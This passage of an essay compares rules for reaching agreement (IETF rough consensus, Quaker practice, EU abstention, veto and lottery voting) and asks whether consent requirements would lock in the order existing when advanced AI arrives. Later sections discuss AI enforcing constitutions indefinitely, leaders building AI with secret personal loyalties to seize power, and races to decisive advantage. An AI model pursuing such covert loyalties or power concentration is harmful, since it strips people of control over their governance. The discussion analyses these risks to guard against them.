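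The chair can overrule everyone in the working group, but must defend the ruling to people outside it if an objector appeals. Under the IETF's 1996 standards process, the objector first raises the matter with the chair, then with the area director who oversees the working group, then with the steering group that approves standards, and finally with the Internet Architecture Board. The objector has two months from the time the decision becomes public. The board can annul a decision and send it back, but it cannot make the steering group's decision itself. An objector who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can complain to the trustees of the Internet Society.

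Resnick views bargaining very differently from Buchanan and Tullock. He rejects deals in which two people withdraw their objections to each other's proposals, because the standard then contains two unsolved problems. He also thinks that if an objector gives up from exhaustion, the group still has to answer the objection. This makes sense because the participants are supposed to be looking for a design that works. A trade helps two towns that want different things from a lake, but it does not stop a network from becoming congested.

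### Taking no part

When an EU foreign policy decision requires unanimity, Article 31 of the EU treaty lets a government abstain and make a formal declaration that exempts it from applying the decision. This is called constructive abstention. The government still accepts that the decision commits the Union, and it must not obstruct the others. The measure fails if at least a third of the member states (nine of the 27), containing at least a third of the EU's population, abstain this way.

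Cyprus abstained like this in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise. Austria, Ireland and Malta did the same in 2022, when the EU funded weapons for Ukraine.

This arrangement gives no extra power to a chair or clerk, because the objecting government alone decides whether to abstain or vote no. For the same reason, it helps a government that wants to stay out of a decision but can't stop one that wants to block everyone else. The 11 governments that asked for more majority voting in 2026 were complaining about that kind of blocking.

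Standing aside also works only if the others can go ahead without the objector. In the earlier example, Y would raise B from 3 to 7 and C from 1 to 6 but cut A from 6 to 5. If B and C can produce their gains alone, A can stand aside and keep its 6. But if Y needs the unit that A would lose, A's abstention blocks the plan just as a veto would.

| Practice | Who judges an objection | What an objection can do |
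|---|---|---|
| Quaker meeting | The clerk, subject to the meeting's acceptance of the minute | Delay the decision, for longer if members respect the objector |
| Formal consensus | The other members | Block the proposal if they accept that it rests on a shared principle |
| Rough consensus | The chair, subject to appeal | Oblige the group to give an answer |
| Constructive abstention | The objecting government | Exempt that government |

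### Among strangers

Sheeran found that the Quaker method depends on members who know and trust each other and can meet face to face. Around 1970, Pendle Hill's students and staff demanded seats on its governing bodies because they suspected the board's motives, and the discussions became hostile. Other meetings struggled when a dispute over money for Black organisations drew members who rarely attended. These meetings followed the usual procedure, but each side doubted the other's good faith. Some Friends told Sheeran that the method worked better at the Service Committee, where most employees were not Quakers but worked together every day.

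Trust among colleagues can therefore replace a shared religion. IETF participants often lack both, since they may know each other only from a mailing list. But they can apply a common test, such as checking whether a protocol congests a network. Their standards are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes one can refuse to implement it, although refusing may be costly if its customers expect the standard.

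Humanity has no such test for many of the questions that advanced AI could raise. Suppose someone objects to creating digital minds because he believes that only God should create minds. A chair would have to take a position on his religion to rule that the group had answered him. Any body that heard an appeal would face the same problem. A chair whom everyone had to obey would also have more power than a veto holder, because a veto holder can only keep things as they are, while the chair could let a change through over the objections of billions.

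The outlets for dissent would also disappear, because nobody can stand aside from a change that affects the whole planet, and there is nowhere to send people who refuse to unite.

One advantage of the engineers' method at this scale is that numbers alone do not decide. An owner of many chips who created a million voters would gain nothing if they could only repeat each other. But capable AI systems could write a million different objections, many of them plausible, and Resnick wants the group to address every substantive one, even if its author has disappeared. Someone who wanted to keep the status quo could use such objections to overload the group with work.

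A few hundred delegates could meet in person and learn to trust each other. But Quakers in Britain tell members who attend on behalf of a local meeting not to arrive with fixed instructions, since the method works only if people can change their minds. A delegate bound by instructions has something close to a veto. If delegates are free to change their minds, they may reach an agreement that the people who sent them still oppose. Those people would have to trust both their delegate and whoever declared the agreement. People who trust neither have good reason to prefer a voting rule whose result they can check for themselves.

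## Which voting rules protect dissenters without favouring the starting point?

Unanimity protects a lone dissenter but favours the status quo, while a simple majority does neither. To protect dissenters without favouring the status quo, economists have tried changing what voters can express on a ballot or what happens if they fail to agree.

### A "no" that isn't a veto

Under unanimity, someone with mild doubts must either approve a proposal or block it. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) propose letting each voter consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and enough voters consent, for example more than half.

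Suppose three people are considering a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. They all want the same thing, and each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. Their best rule is to adopt the reform when at least two have favourable evidence, which makes them right 74 per cent of the time.

Unanimity discourages the three voters from voting on their evidence. A voter with unfavourable evidence knows that his "no" matters only if the other two vote yes. If they do, their evidence is probably favourable and his is probably misleading. In equilibrium he therefore votes yes about a third of the time, and the group is right only 65 per cent of the time. If he can dissent without blocking the reform, all three can vote on their evidence, and the group is right 74 per cent of the time. Bouton and colleagues give the unanimity result as 88 per cent, which is 65 as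 a share of 74.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2017), in *Unanimous rules in the laboratory*, tested this on students in Bonn. A computer chose a red or a blue jar, and each member of a group of nine saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted on the jar's colour, with red as the status quo. Groups picked the wrong jar 38.3 per cent of the time under unanimity, 12.7 per cent with the veto option and 12.3 per cent under simple majority. Under unanimity, students who had seen a red ball blocked blue 47 per cent of the time, twice as often as the theory predicts.

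The advantage disappeared when one red ball was almost conclusive. Unanimity then did slightly, but not significantly, better than the veto option. The students also could not talk before voting. Bouton and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which such discussion made the choice of rule matter much less.

The United Nations Security Council uses a similar rule. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The UN Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council has long allowed them to abstain without blocking a resolution. Of the 1,068 resolutions it passed between 1946 and 1997, 300 lacked the explicit support of at least one permanent member. In 1973 Resolution 344 passed even though all five abstained.

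Bouton and colleagues prove that in their basic model no voter would object to replacing unanimity with this rule, even after learning his own interests and evidence. A person with a vital interest is as safe as before because he keeps his veto. The proof compares unanimity with the equilibrium in which people use the new option sensibly. In another equilibrium they ignore it, and the results are the same as under unanimity.

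Everyone can accept the rule because it preserves the privilege of the status quo. In the example of A, B and C, where S = (6, 3, 1) is the status quo, A can still veto Y = (5, 7, 6) or hold out for a larger payment. The rule prevents people from blocking changes by mistake, but they can still block them out of self-interest.

Bouton and colleagues also suggest a rule under which a proposal fails only if more than a set number of people veto it. If that number is five, a lone holdout can no longer demand a payment, but a homeowner also can't save his house unless at least five other people veto the proposal too.

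### Blocking power in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different kind of veto in 1981. It treats the status quo like any other option, and the number of options a group can block depends on the group's size. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *t* voters can block ⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are ten voters and five options, four voters can block one option, six can block two, and a lone voter cannot block any. At least one option always remains unblocked.

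Suppose A, B and C choose from S, S' = (2, 4, 4), X = (7, 4, 2) and Y, and each can block one option. A blocks S', its worst option. S is the worst option for both B and C, so either of them can block it. X and Y remain, whether the parties start at S or at S'. The group then needs another rule to choose between them. Under majority rule, B and C would choose Y, which leaves A with 5.

A group's power to block an option depends on what else is on the list. Suppose three of ten voters can block any one of five options, including a plan they hate. If the plan's supporters replace it with ten slightly different versions, there are 14 options and the three voters can block only four, so at least six versions of the plan remain.

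This problem is especially serious when a computer can write unlimited options. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, discuss the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a divided group and uses votes to choose among them. They object that its voting rule lets a slight majority override everyone else, and propose Moulin's veto instead. They measure a set of options by how often the AI model would write them, rather than by counting them.

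Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and one that insults a minority 1 per cent of the time. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than 1 per cent of the voters can block the insulting summary if its members prefer all the neutral summaries to it. Under the Habermas machine's rule, the insulting summary could win if it appeared once in 100 drafts and a slight majority preferred it.

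Participants can't gain power by submitting copies, because the model's output determines how much each option counts. But that gives power to whoever chooses or trains the model. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having it write from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. In their tests, common voting rules sometimes picked statements that sizeable groups would block. Statements that an AI wrote to find common ground did well, unless the model was a poor match for the population. But ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the tests don't show how real opponents would react.

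*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) mentions work that applies the idea to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. It also discusses a version that can be adjusted to give majorities more power or minorities more protection. A veto helps a minority avoid what it dislikes, but does not necessarily help it get anything it wants. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) works on reconciling the proportional veto with a guarantee of representation.

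Anyone whom the status quo favours loses by switching from unanimity to the proportional veto. A could count on at least 6 from S, so A would refuse to switch. Very small groups also lose their protection, because the rule considers how many people object to an option but ignores how much it would hurt them. If a country of 10 million people wants to flood a village of 200, the villagers can block one plan only if the list contains more than 50,000 plans.

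### A lottery if consensus fails

Suppose 55 voters value A at 100, C at 80 and B at 0, while 45 value B at 100, C at 80 and A at 0. Everyone would be fairly happy with C, but if a failed attempt at consensus led to a majority vote, the 55 would block C because they could then win the vote for A.

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose a random draw instead. Each voter names one option on a consensus ballot and a favourite on a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise the group adopts the option on a fall-back ballot drawn at random.

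The draw would produce A with a probability of 55 per cent and B with a probability of 45 per cent. It is therefore worth 55 to each supporter of A and 45 to each supporter of B, and all 100 prefer C at 80. No option has an advantage because it is already in force. Nobody gains by lying on the fall-back ballot either, since it matters only if the group draws it. (Moulin's veto also leads to C here, because the 45 can block A and the 55 can block B.)

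But a single voter can still prevent consensus. If one supporter of B values C at only 30, he will refuse it because he values a draw at 45, and the average value to the group will fall from about 80 to about 50. The rule in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) reduces this power by letting people approve an option on condition that enough others do. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 5 means that he approves of the option if fewer than 5 per cent of voters withhold their approval. Each voter controls an equal share of the winning probability, which goes to the most widely approved option among those he approves of.

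If 99 voters rate C at 5 and one refuses it, C wins with a probability of 99 per cent and the objector's favourite with 1 per cent. If all 45 supporters of B withdrew their approval of C to exploit the others, the supporters of A would automatically withdraw theirs too, and the probabilities would return to 55 per cent for A and 45 per cent for B. A higher rating tolerates more real objectors but protects less against people who pretend to object.

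Majorities have little reason to adopt such a rule. Heitzig and colleagues had 616 online participants divide money in groups of five, first by plurality voting and then by the conditional method. When they could choose between the two, 32 per cent chose the conditional method. Those who were more likely to be in the majority tended to prefer plurality voting. A beneficiary of the status quo would also resist a lottery. If A, B and C chose among S, X and Y, A would get about 5.7 on average from the draw, but can already keep 6.

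The lottery is also dangerous for anyone with something vital to lose. If 99 people want a plan that would ruin the hundredth, he can refuse consensus, but he still has a 99 per cent chance of being ruined by the draw. One fanatic among 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of getting his way each time the group resorts to the basic draw, and a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once in 100 draws. Heitzig and Simmons suggest requiring a minimum level of support to exclude options that people consider dangerous, but that would not stop a dangerous option with many supporters. Heitzig and colleagues recommend lotteries only for frequent decisions that are not momentous.

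### Defaults that expire

A group can also keep its voting rule and limit how long its decisions last. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the group renews it. If any change needs 60 per cent of the votes, a permanent law survives as long as more than 40 per cent support it, but a law with a sunset clause needs 60 per cent at every renewal.

If a law expires unless everyone agrees to renew it, the rule favours whatever follows when the law expires, as with the EU's original freeze on Russian assets. Renewing laws by simple majority favours neither keeping a law nor letting it expire, but it weakens the group's promises. If a religious minority agreed to join a country in return for an exemption from military service, the majority could let the exemption expire at the first renewal.

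Another option is a default that everyone dislikes. If A, B and C would all get nothing without an agreement, an equal split of the gain from Y gives them 6 each, compared with 8.7, 5.7 and 3.7 if they start from S. The risk is that the talks fail and the default takes effect. In 2011 the US Congress tried to force a budget compromise by scheduling automatic spending cuts that both parties were supposed to find unacceptable. The parties did not agree on a replacement, and the cuts took effect in 2013.

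Opponents of a new law can ask for a sunset clause in return for their consent, and supporters give up little if they expect the law to be renewed. Adding a sunset clause to an existing permanent law is much harder, because the law's beneficiaries can refuse. A small group that wants sunset clauses on laws that threaten it may still want the laws that protect it to be permanent.

### Higher thresholds for what cannot be undone

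Many constitutions already require more votes for an amendment than for an ordinary law, and a group could likewise require more votes for irreversible decisions. The earlier example of waiting a year to learn whether a change is good shows how high the threshold might be. Suppose the change is worth 10 if it is good and −*L* if it is bad, waiting reduces the payoff by *c*, and *p* is the probability that the change is good. Acting now is worth 10*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average and waiting is worth 10*p* − *c*, so the group should act now if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*.

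If the group can end a bad trial after losing 2, and would lose 1 by waiting, it needs to be only 50 per cent confident that the change is good. The loss from a bad change, *L*, is larger when the change is irreversible because the harm continues.

| Loss if the change is bad | Confidence needed if waiting costs 1 | Confidence needed if waiting costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 80% |
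| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The required confidence is below 100 per cent unless the possible loss is infinite or waiting does no harm. It also falls as the harm from delay grows, so it doesn't depend on irreversibility alone.

If 95 per cent of voters rely on the same mistaken report, though, their agreement doesn't make the change 95 per cent likely to be good. The model of Bouton and colleagues gives more direct support for varying the threshold. In it, the best number of consenting votes depends on the group's size and the quality of evidence.

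A scaled threshold would take away people's vetoes over reversible decisions, so anyone who profits from holding out on those decisions would oppose it. It also wouldn't fully protect small groups, since ten people in a town of 10,000 could not stop an irreversible plan even under a 99 per cent rule. They would need a right that protects their own homes or lives whatever the town's voting rule.

If the higher threshold applied only to proposals for change, it would favour the status quo again by exempting inaction, which can also be irreversible. Suppose a town must decide whether to stop a company from felling an ancient forest under an existing permit. A ban would be the change, but the town could lift it next year, whereas nobody could restore the forest. The higher threshold should therefore apply to letting the felling continue. But someone would have to decide which option is harder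 to undo, and the company might argue that a year's delay would bankrupt it.

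## Would a consent requirement lock in the order that exists when advanced AI arrives?

Some decisions about advanced AI could be much harder to undo than felling a forest. People might redesign human biology, create new kinds of minds or divide up other star systems. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should put off such steps for a very long time. It would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level and keep it there, then enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future it wants, and only afterwards start to build that future. Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more. William MacAskill, who helped to popularise the idea, has spoken of ten thousand years, and once of a million.

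Neither Ord nor MacAskill asks for unanimity. Ord thinks humanity should be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, but he does not say how to measure the confidence of billions of people. For choices that would close off many others, such as deliberate extinction, he suggests a delay or a large supermajority. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also favours waiting many centuries before settling the stars. He relies less on debate than on letting different societies try different ways of life, with fairly free migration between them and limits to keep any one from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. In an interview, he said he hoped people with different values would find a goal they could all support.

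### A pause that nobody can end

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a long reflection might never end. People who grew up in it would know only a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop.

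A demanding threshold alone would only delay the end of the reflection. If there is a 10 per cent chance in each decade that people reach a consensus to move on, the reflection lasts about a century on average and is certain to end eventually. But if people get used to it and the chance halves every decade, there is about an 81 per cent chance that it never ends.

Hanson also thinks that irreversible change is harder to prevent than it sounds, because many small choices move in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He thinks stopping them would take a world government far more intrusive than one that guarded only against nuclear war or pandemics, but Ord wants only the minimum of binding international rules.

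Defenders replied that the reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out irreversible ones. Hanson answered that the difference is one of difficulty, since with enough effort people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Someone would have to decide how hard is too hard. Another defender pointed out that most of human history was static, so people could probably live with a long pause. That is a fair answer to the charge that the plan is impossible, but it strengthens Hanson's main worry, because people who adapt easily to a static world have less reason to leave it.

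Some of the disagreement is about values. Several people thought even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than competition that gradually eliminated everything people now care about. Hanson said he would prefer an unregulated economy of human minds copied onto computers to an endless reflection. One person suggested a more modest version, in which governments pause only the most advanced AI for some decades, until they agree how to continue, while medicine and economic growth go on.

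Felix Stocker raised a different problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). To remove the risk of nuclear war, the world might need a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. The same is true of raising human intelligence so that people reflect better, or extending lives so that those who begin the reflection can finish it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports the resulting argument that it makes no sense to divide the future into a stage for safety and a later stage for reflection. If Stocker is right, a consent rule during the reflection would protect arrangements that people had made hurriedly in order to reach it.

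He also expects someone to break the reflection. A group that set off to explore the galaxy while the others were still thinking might gain a great deal, and the more likely this is, the less reason anyone has to wait. Stocker concludes that if breaking away were known to be worthwhile, everyone would know that the reflection could not be completed. This is too strong, because the reflection can hold even when the first group to leave would gain a lot. Suppose a completed reflection is worth 100 to each of ten groups, breaking away first is worth 60, and waiting while another group breaks away is worth 10. Each group should wait if it thinks the chance that at least one other will leave is below 44 per cent. If each of the other nine independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 37 per cent and the reflection holds. At 7 per cent each, that chance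 is 48 per cent and everyone has a reason to leave.

Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent such a collapse. He also doubts that people would ever converge, because good values may be irreconcilable. If people never converge, a rule that requires everyone to agree would never be satisfied.

### Enforcement that does not wear out

Vetoes have often ended because the people behind them died or because somebody found a way around them, as EU governments did over Russia's assets. Advanced AI could prevent both the deaths and the workarounds.

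In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely. MacAskill summarises the method in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought. A dominant power trains an AI to understand a constitution and gives the AI the goal of enforcing it. The power then puts the AI in charge of the police and the army, or builds robots for both that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that nobody can easily destroy them all. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court had to interpret the constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the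 treaty.

If that constitution required everyone's consent for any amendment, no later majority could evade the clause by reinterpreting it to suit itself. But the same method could enforce majority rule or an expiry date, so the danger comes from the constitution's content as well as from the power to enforce it.

Other technologies could have similar effects without a constitution. If people can live indefinitely, they never have to give up a veto. If they can design their successors, they can pass on their own opinions. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them for as long as they liked.

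Leaders would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if they had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they would more likely than not survive 13 periods, or about 82,000 years.

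Nobody has shown that an AI can keep its goals unchanged for even a few decades. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he called it a weak point of his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not confident that such technologies will arrive, but thinks it reasonably likely that events within people's lifetimes will have effects that last this long.

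### What happens if nobody agrees?

Several proposals about the future of AI already include some test of consent. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Companies may now develop such systems unless governments stop them, whereas under the ban nobody could develop them until enough scientists and members of the public agreed.

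Broad consensus is less than unanimity, so a single scientist could not keep the ban in place. But the statement does not specify who decides when scientists broadly agree, and a government could exaggerate or dismiss the doubts of a few to get the outcome it wants. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. Scientists may also be unable to establish that a system is safe without building something close to it. The ban could then prevent the research needed to lift it, unless governments licensed their own project, which would have a monopoly.

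Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligent AI should act on people's wishes without holding a vote. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act only where those wishes cohered. One person's objection would not necessarily stop it, but it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers from imposing their own values and to give everyone else less reason to fight over who built the first such AI.

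Where people's improved wishes conflicted, the AI would leave matters alone, so existing laws and property would stay in place. If those wishes opposed the whole project, the AI would shut down, and the next developer might build one that consulted nobody.

In this scheme, the AI predicts what people would consent to. Rothbard's objection to theorists who merely assume consent applies even more strongly here. Someone who disputed the AI's account of his improved wishes could hardly prove it wrong, because the AI would claim to know more about them than he did. Critics also doubt that people would agree on much even after their wishes were improved, and the result might depend on the order in which the AI imagined them learning things. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating the idea as a practical plan.

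*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests a narrower consent requirement. New laws and treaties could forbid anyone to travel beyond the solar system, or to claim resources there, without international agreement. This would help countries that have no means of getting there, whereas current American policy is very permissive towards companies that extract resources in space and so favours whoever arrives first.

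*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025) proposes a short pause. The country with the most advanced AI would stop development for a month, then decide whether to take another month, and so on. It might also invite representatives of every country to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If a month was too short, the representatives could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and keep negotiating. The paper uses "viatopia" to mean a society that can find its way to a nearly ideal future without knowing in advance what that would be, and *Better Futures* (2025) treats the long reflection as only one version of it.

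| Proposal | Agreement it asks for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Confidence in humanity's broad aims | No irreversible steps |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | The ban stays, once governments have adopted it |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Wishes that an AI predicts will cohere | The AI does not act |
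| MacAskill's space clause | International agreement | Nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system |
| MacAskill's one-month pause | A decision by the leading country to renew it | Development resumes |

The long reflection and the monthly pause have opposite defaults. If extending the pause took unanimity, one government that wanted to resume could end it for everyone.

### Five premises

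The charge that a consent requirement would lock in the existing order depends on five claims:

1. The requirement covers every change that could alter the order.
2. Without agreement, the order stays as it is.
3. At least one veto holder prefers the order to every alternative on offer.
4. No compensation would change that person's mind.
5. Nobody can alter the order without a vote.

If the five claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

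How much the requirement covers depends on its wording. Ord's test applies to irreversible steps, and governments can usually repeal a tax or an inheritance law, so they could keep redistributing wealth by majority vote while everyone held a veto over redesigning the species. But even a narrow rule may govern most future wealth. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and MacAskill notes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. If nobody may claim resources in space without universal consent, the veto covers nearly everything that people could still divide. A veto holder could also use Hanson's point about small changes to argue that a long series of tax laws amounts to an irreversible change.

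A permanent rule does not guarantee a permanent order either. Freezing today's property law would probably not freeze today's distribution of wealth, because of drift. Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the definition. One definition in *What is lock-in* requires that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require only that the range of likely outcomes has become much smaller. On their definition, a consent rule could cause lock-in even if the world came to look nothing like it did when AI arrived, because everyone would be stuck with the process that changed it.

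If everyone alive has a veto, at least one person almost certainly prefers the existing order to every alternative and can block any change. Suppose each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of having that preference. The chance that nobody has it is about 0.03 per cent. If only the 193 members of the United Nations had vetoes, and each had a 2 per cent chance of preferring the existing order, the chance that none did would be about 2 per cent. The exception is an order that everybody dislikes. Ord describes dystopias that nobody wants but that people cannot escape because they fail to coordinate. A unanimous vote could end one of those, but not a dystopia that a small group imposes for its own benefit or one that most people have come to want.

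Advanced AI might make compensation easier to afford. If the world became a thousand times richer, the winners could make almost any loser richer than ever. MacAskill similarly argues that rival governments would do better with 80 per cent of a very large pie than with an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. But a bigger gain also gives every veto holder more to hold out for. If each of eight billion people demanded a billionth of the gain, their demands would add up to eight times the gain. Some people would still refuse any payment on moral grounds, and others might care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, an advantage they would not regain if everyone became richer.

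People have often found ways to act without a vote, as with the cluster bomb treaty and the WTO members' arbitration arrangement. These worked because the members were free to act without the objector. An AI that enforced the consent rule everywhere would remove that freedom, so advanced AI could affect the fifth claim more than the others. Until someone builds such an AI, any developer with enough chips can proceed without asking the rest of the world.

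### A race instead of a freeze

A consent requirement might not preserve the existing order. Developers do not currently need the world's permission to build more capable AI. Governments would all have to agree to stop them, and any government that expected to gain from a race could refuse. The race would then continue during the negotiations, and the order that negotiators were trying to protect or replace could disappear before they finished.

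MacAskill describes the United States and China as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to speed up regardless of what the other does. He sees some hope of escape. Leaders on both sides would probably want to slow down a very rapid transformation, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their own positions. Each would also find it hard to hide a sudden acceleration from the other's spies. Because they would face the same choice repeatedly, each could slow down for as long as the other did. He admits that laws against faster software improvement would be hard to enforce, but limits on chip production or power stations might work better because other countries can see the facilities.

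If the race continues, somebody may win it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, and that a country or alliance with such an advantage would probably try to keep it. Failed talks would then still have led to lock-in, but of an order chosen by the winner. If talks fail before anyone can enforce rules on everyone, the race continues, but if they fail after that, the rules of whoever has that power stay in force.

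### Why ask everyone?

The risk of lock-in is also the best argument for requiring consent, because without it a much smaller group may choose for everybody else. A dictator used to need soldiers and officials who would follow orders. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose analysis MacAskill summarises, warn that AI could remove this need. A leader could build AI systems that were loyal to him personally, or that had secret loyalties nobody else could detect. A small group could also have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and need never listen to an opposing argument.

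Moral error is another danger. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill concludes that people today probably hold some views that later generations will find abominable. A dissenter with a veto could stop a confident majority from making such a mistake permanent, but could also block its correction, as any Quaker slaveholder could have done under a unanimity rule. The risk of moral error therefore supports a veto over irreversible steps much better than a veto over reforms.

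Leaving out a consent requirement would also favor some groups over others. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are most powerful when space travel becomes possible could keep them indefinitely. If governments auction them, the richest will get most of them. The objection that a veto lets one person decide for all of humanity also applies to a first-come rule, which would let one company do so by launching a spacecraft.

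These reasons support broad consent more clearly than unanimous consent. A small group that wanted to seize power could not win even 80 per cent of a free vote, so unanimity is not needed to stop it. Minorities of less than a fifth could be outvoted under an 80 per cent rule, so they would still need rights that no majority could remove.

A consent rule can prevent a coup only if someone can enforce it. MacAskill wants AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But an AI that could enforce the rule against everyone could also make it permanent, which brings back Hanson's problem.

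MacAskill would reduce that risk by making major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. Because AI could greatly speed up events, the limit could instead depend on how much computation has been done. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also points to Intelsat, which began under temporary agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

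An expiry date is more dangerous for a rule that restrains the strongest party. If the rule lapsed without a replacement, that party could act alone, so it would have a strong reason to let talks on a new rule fail. If the old rule stayed in force until a large majority chose a new one, a minority could keep it in place.
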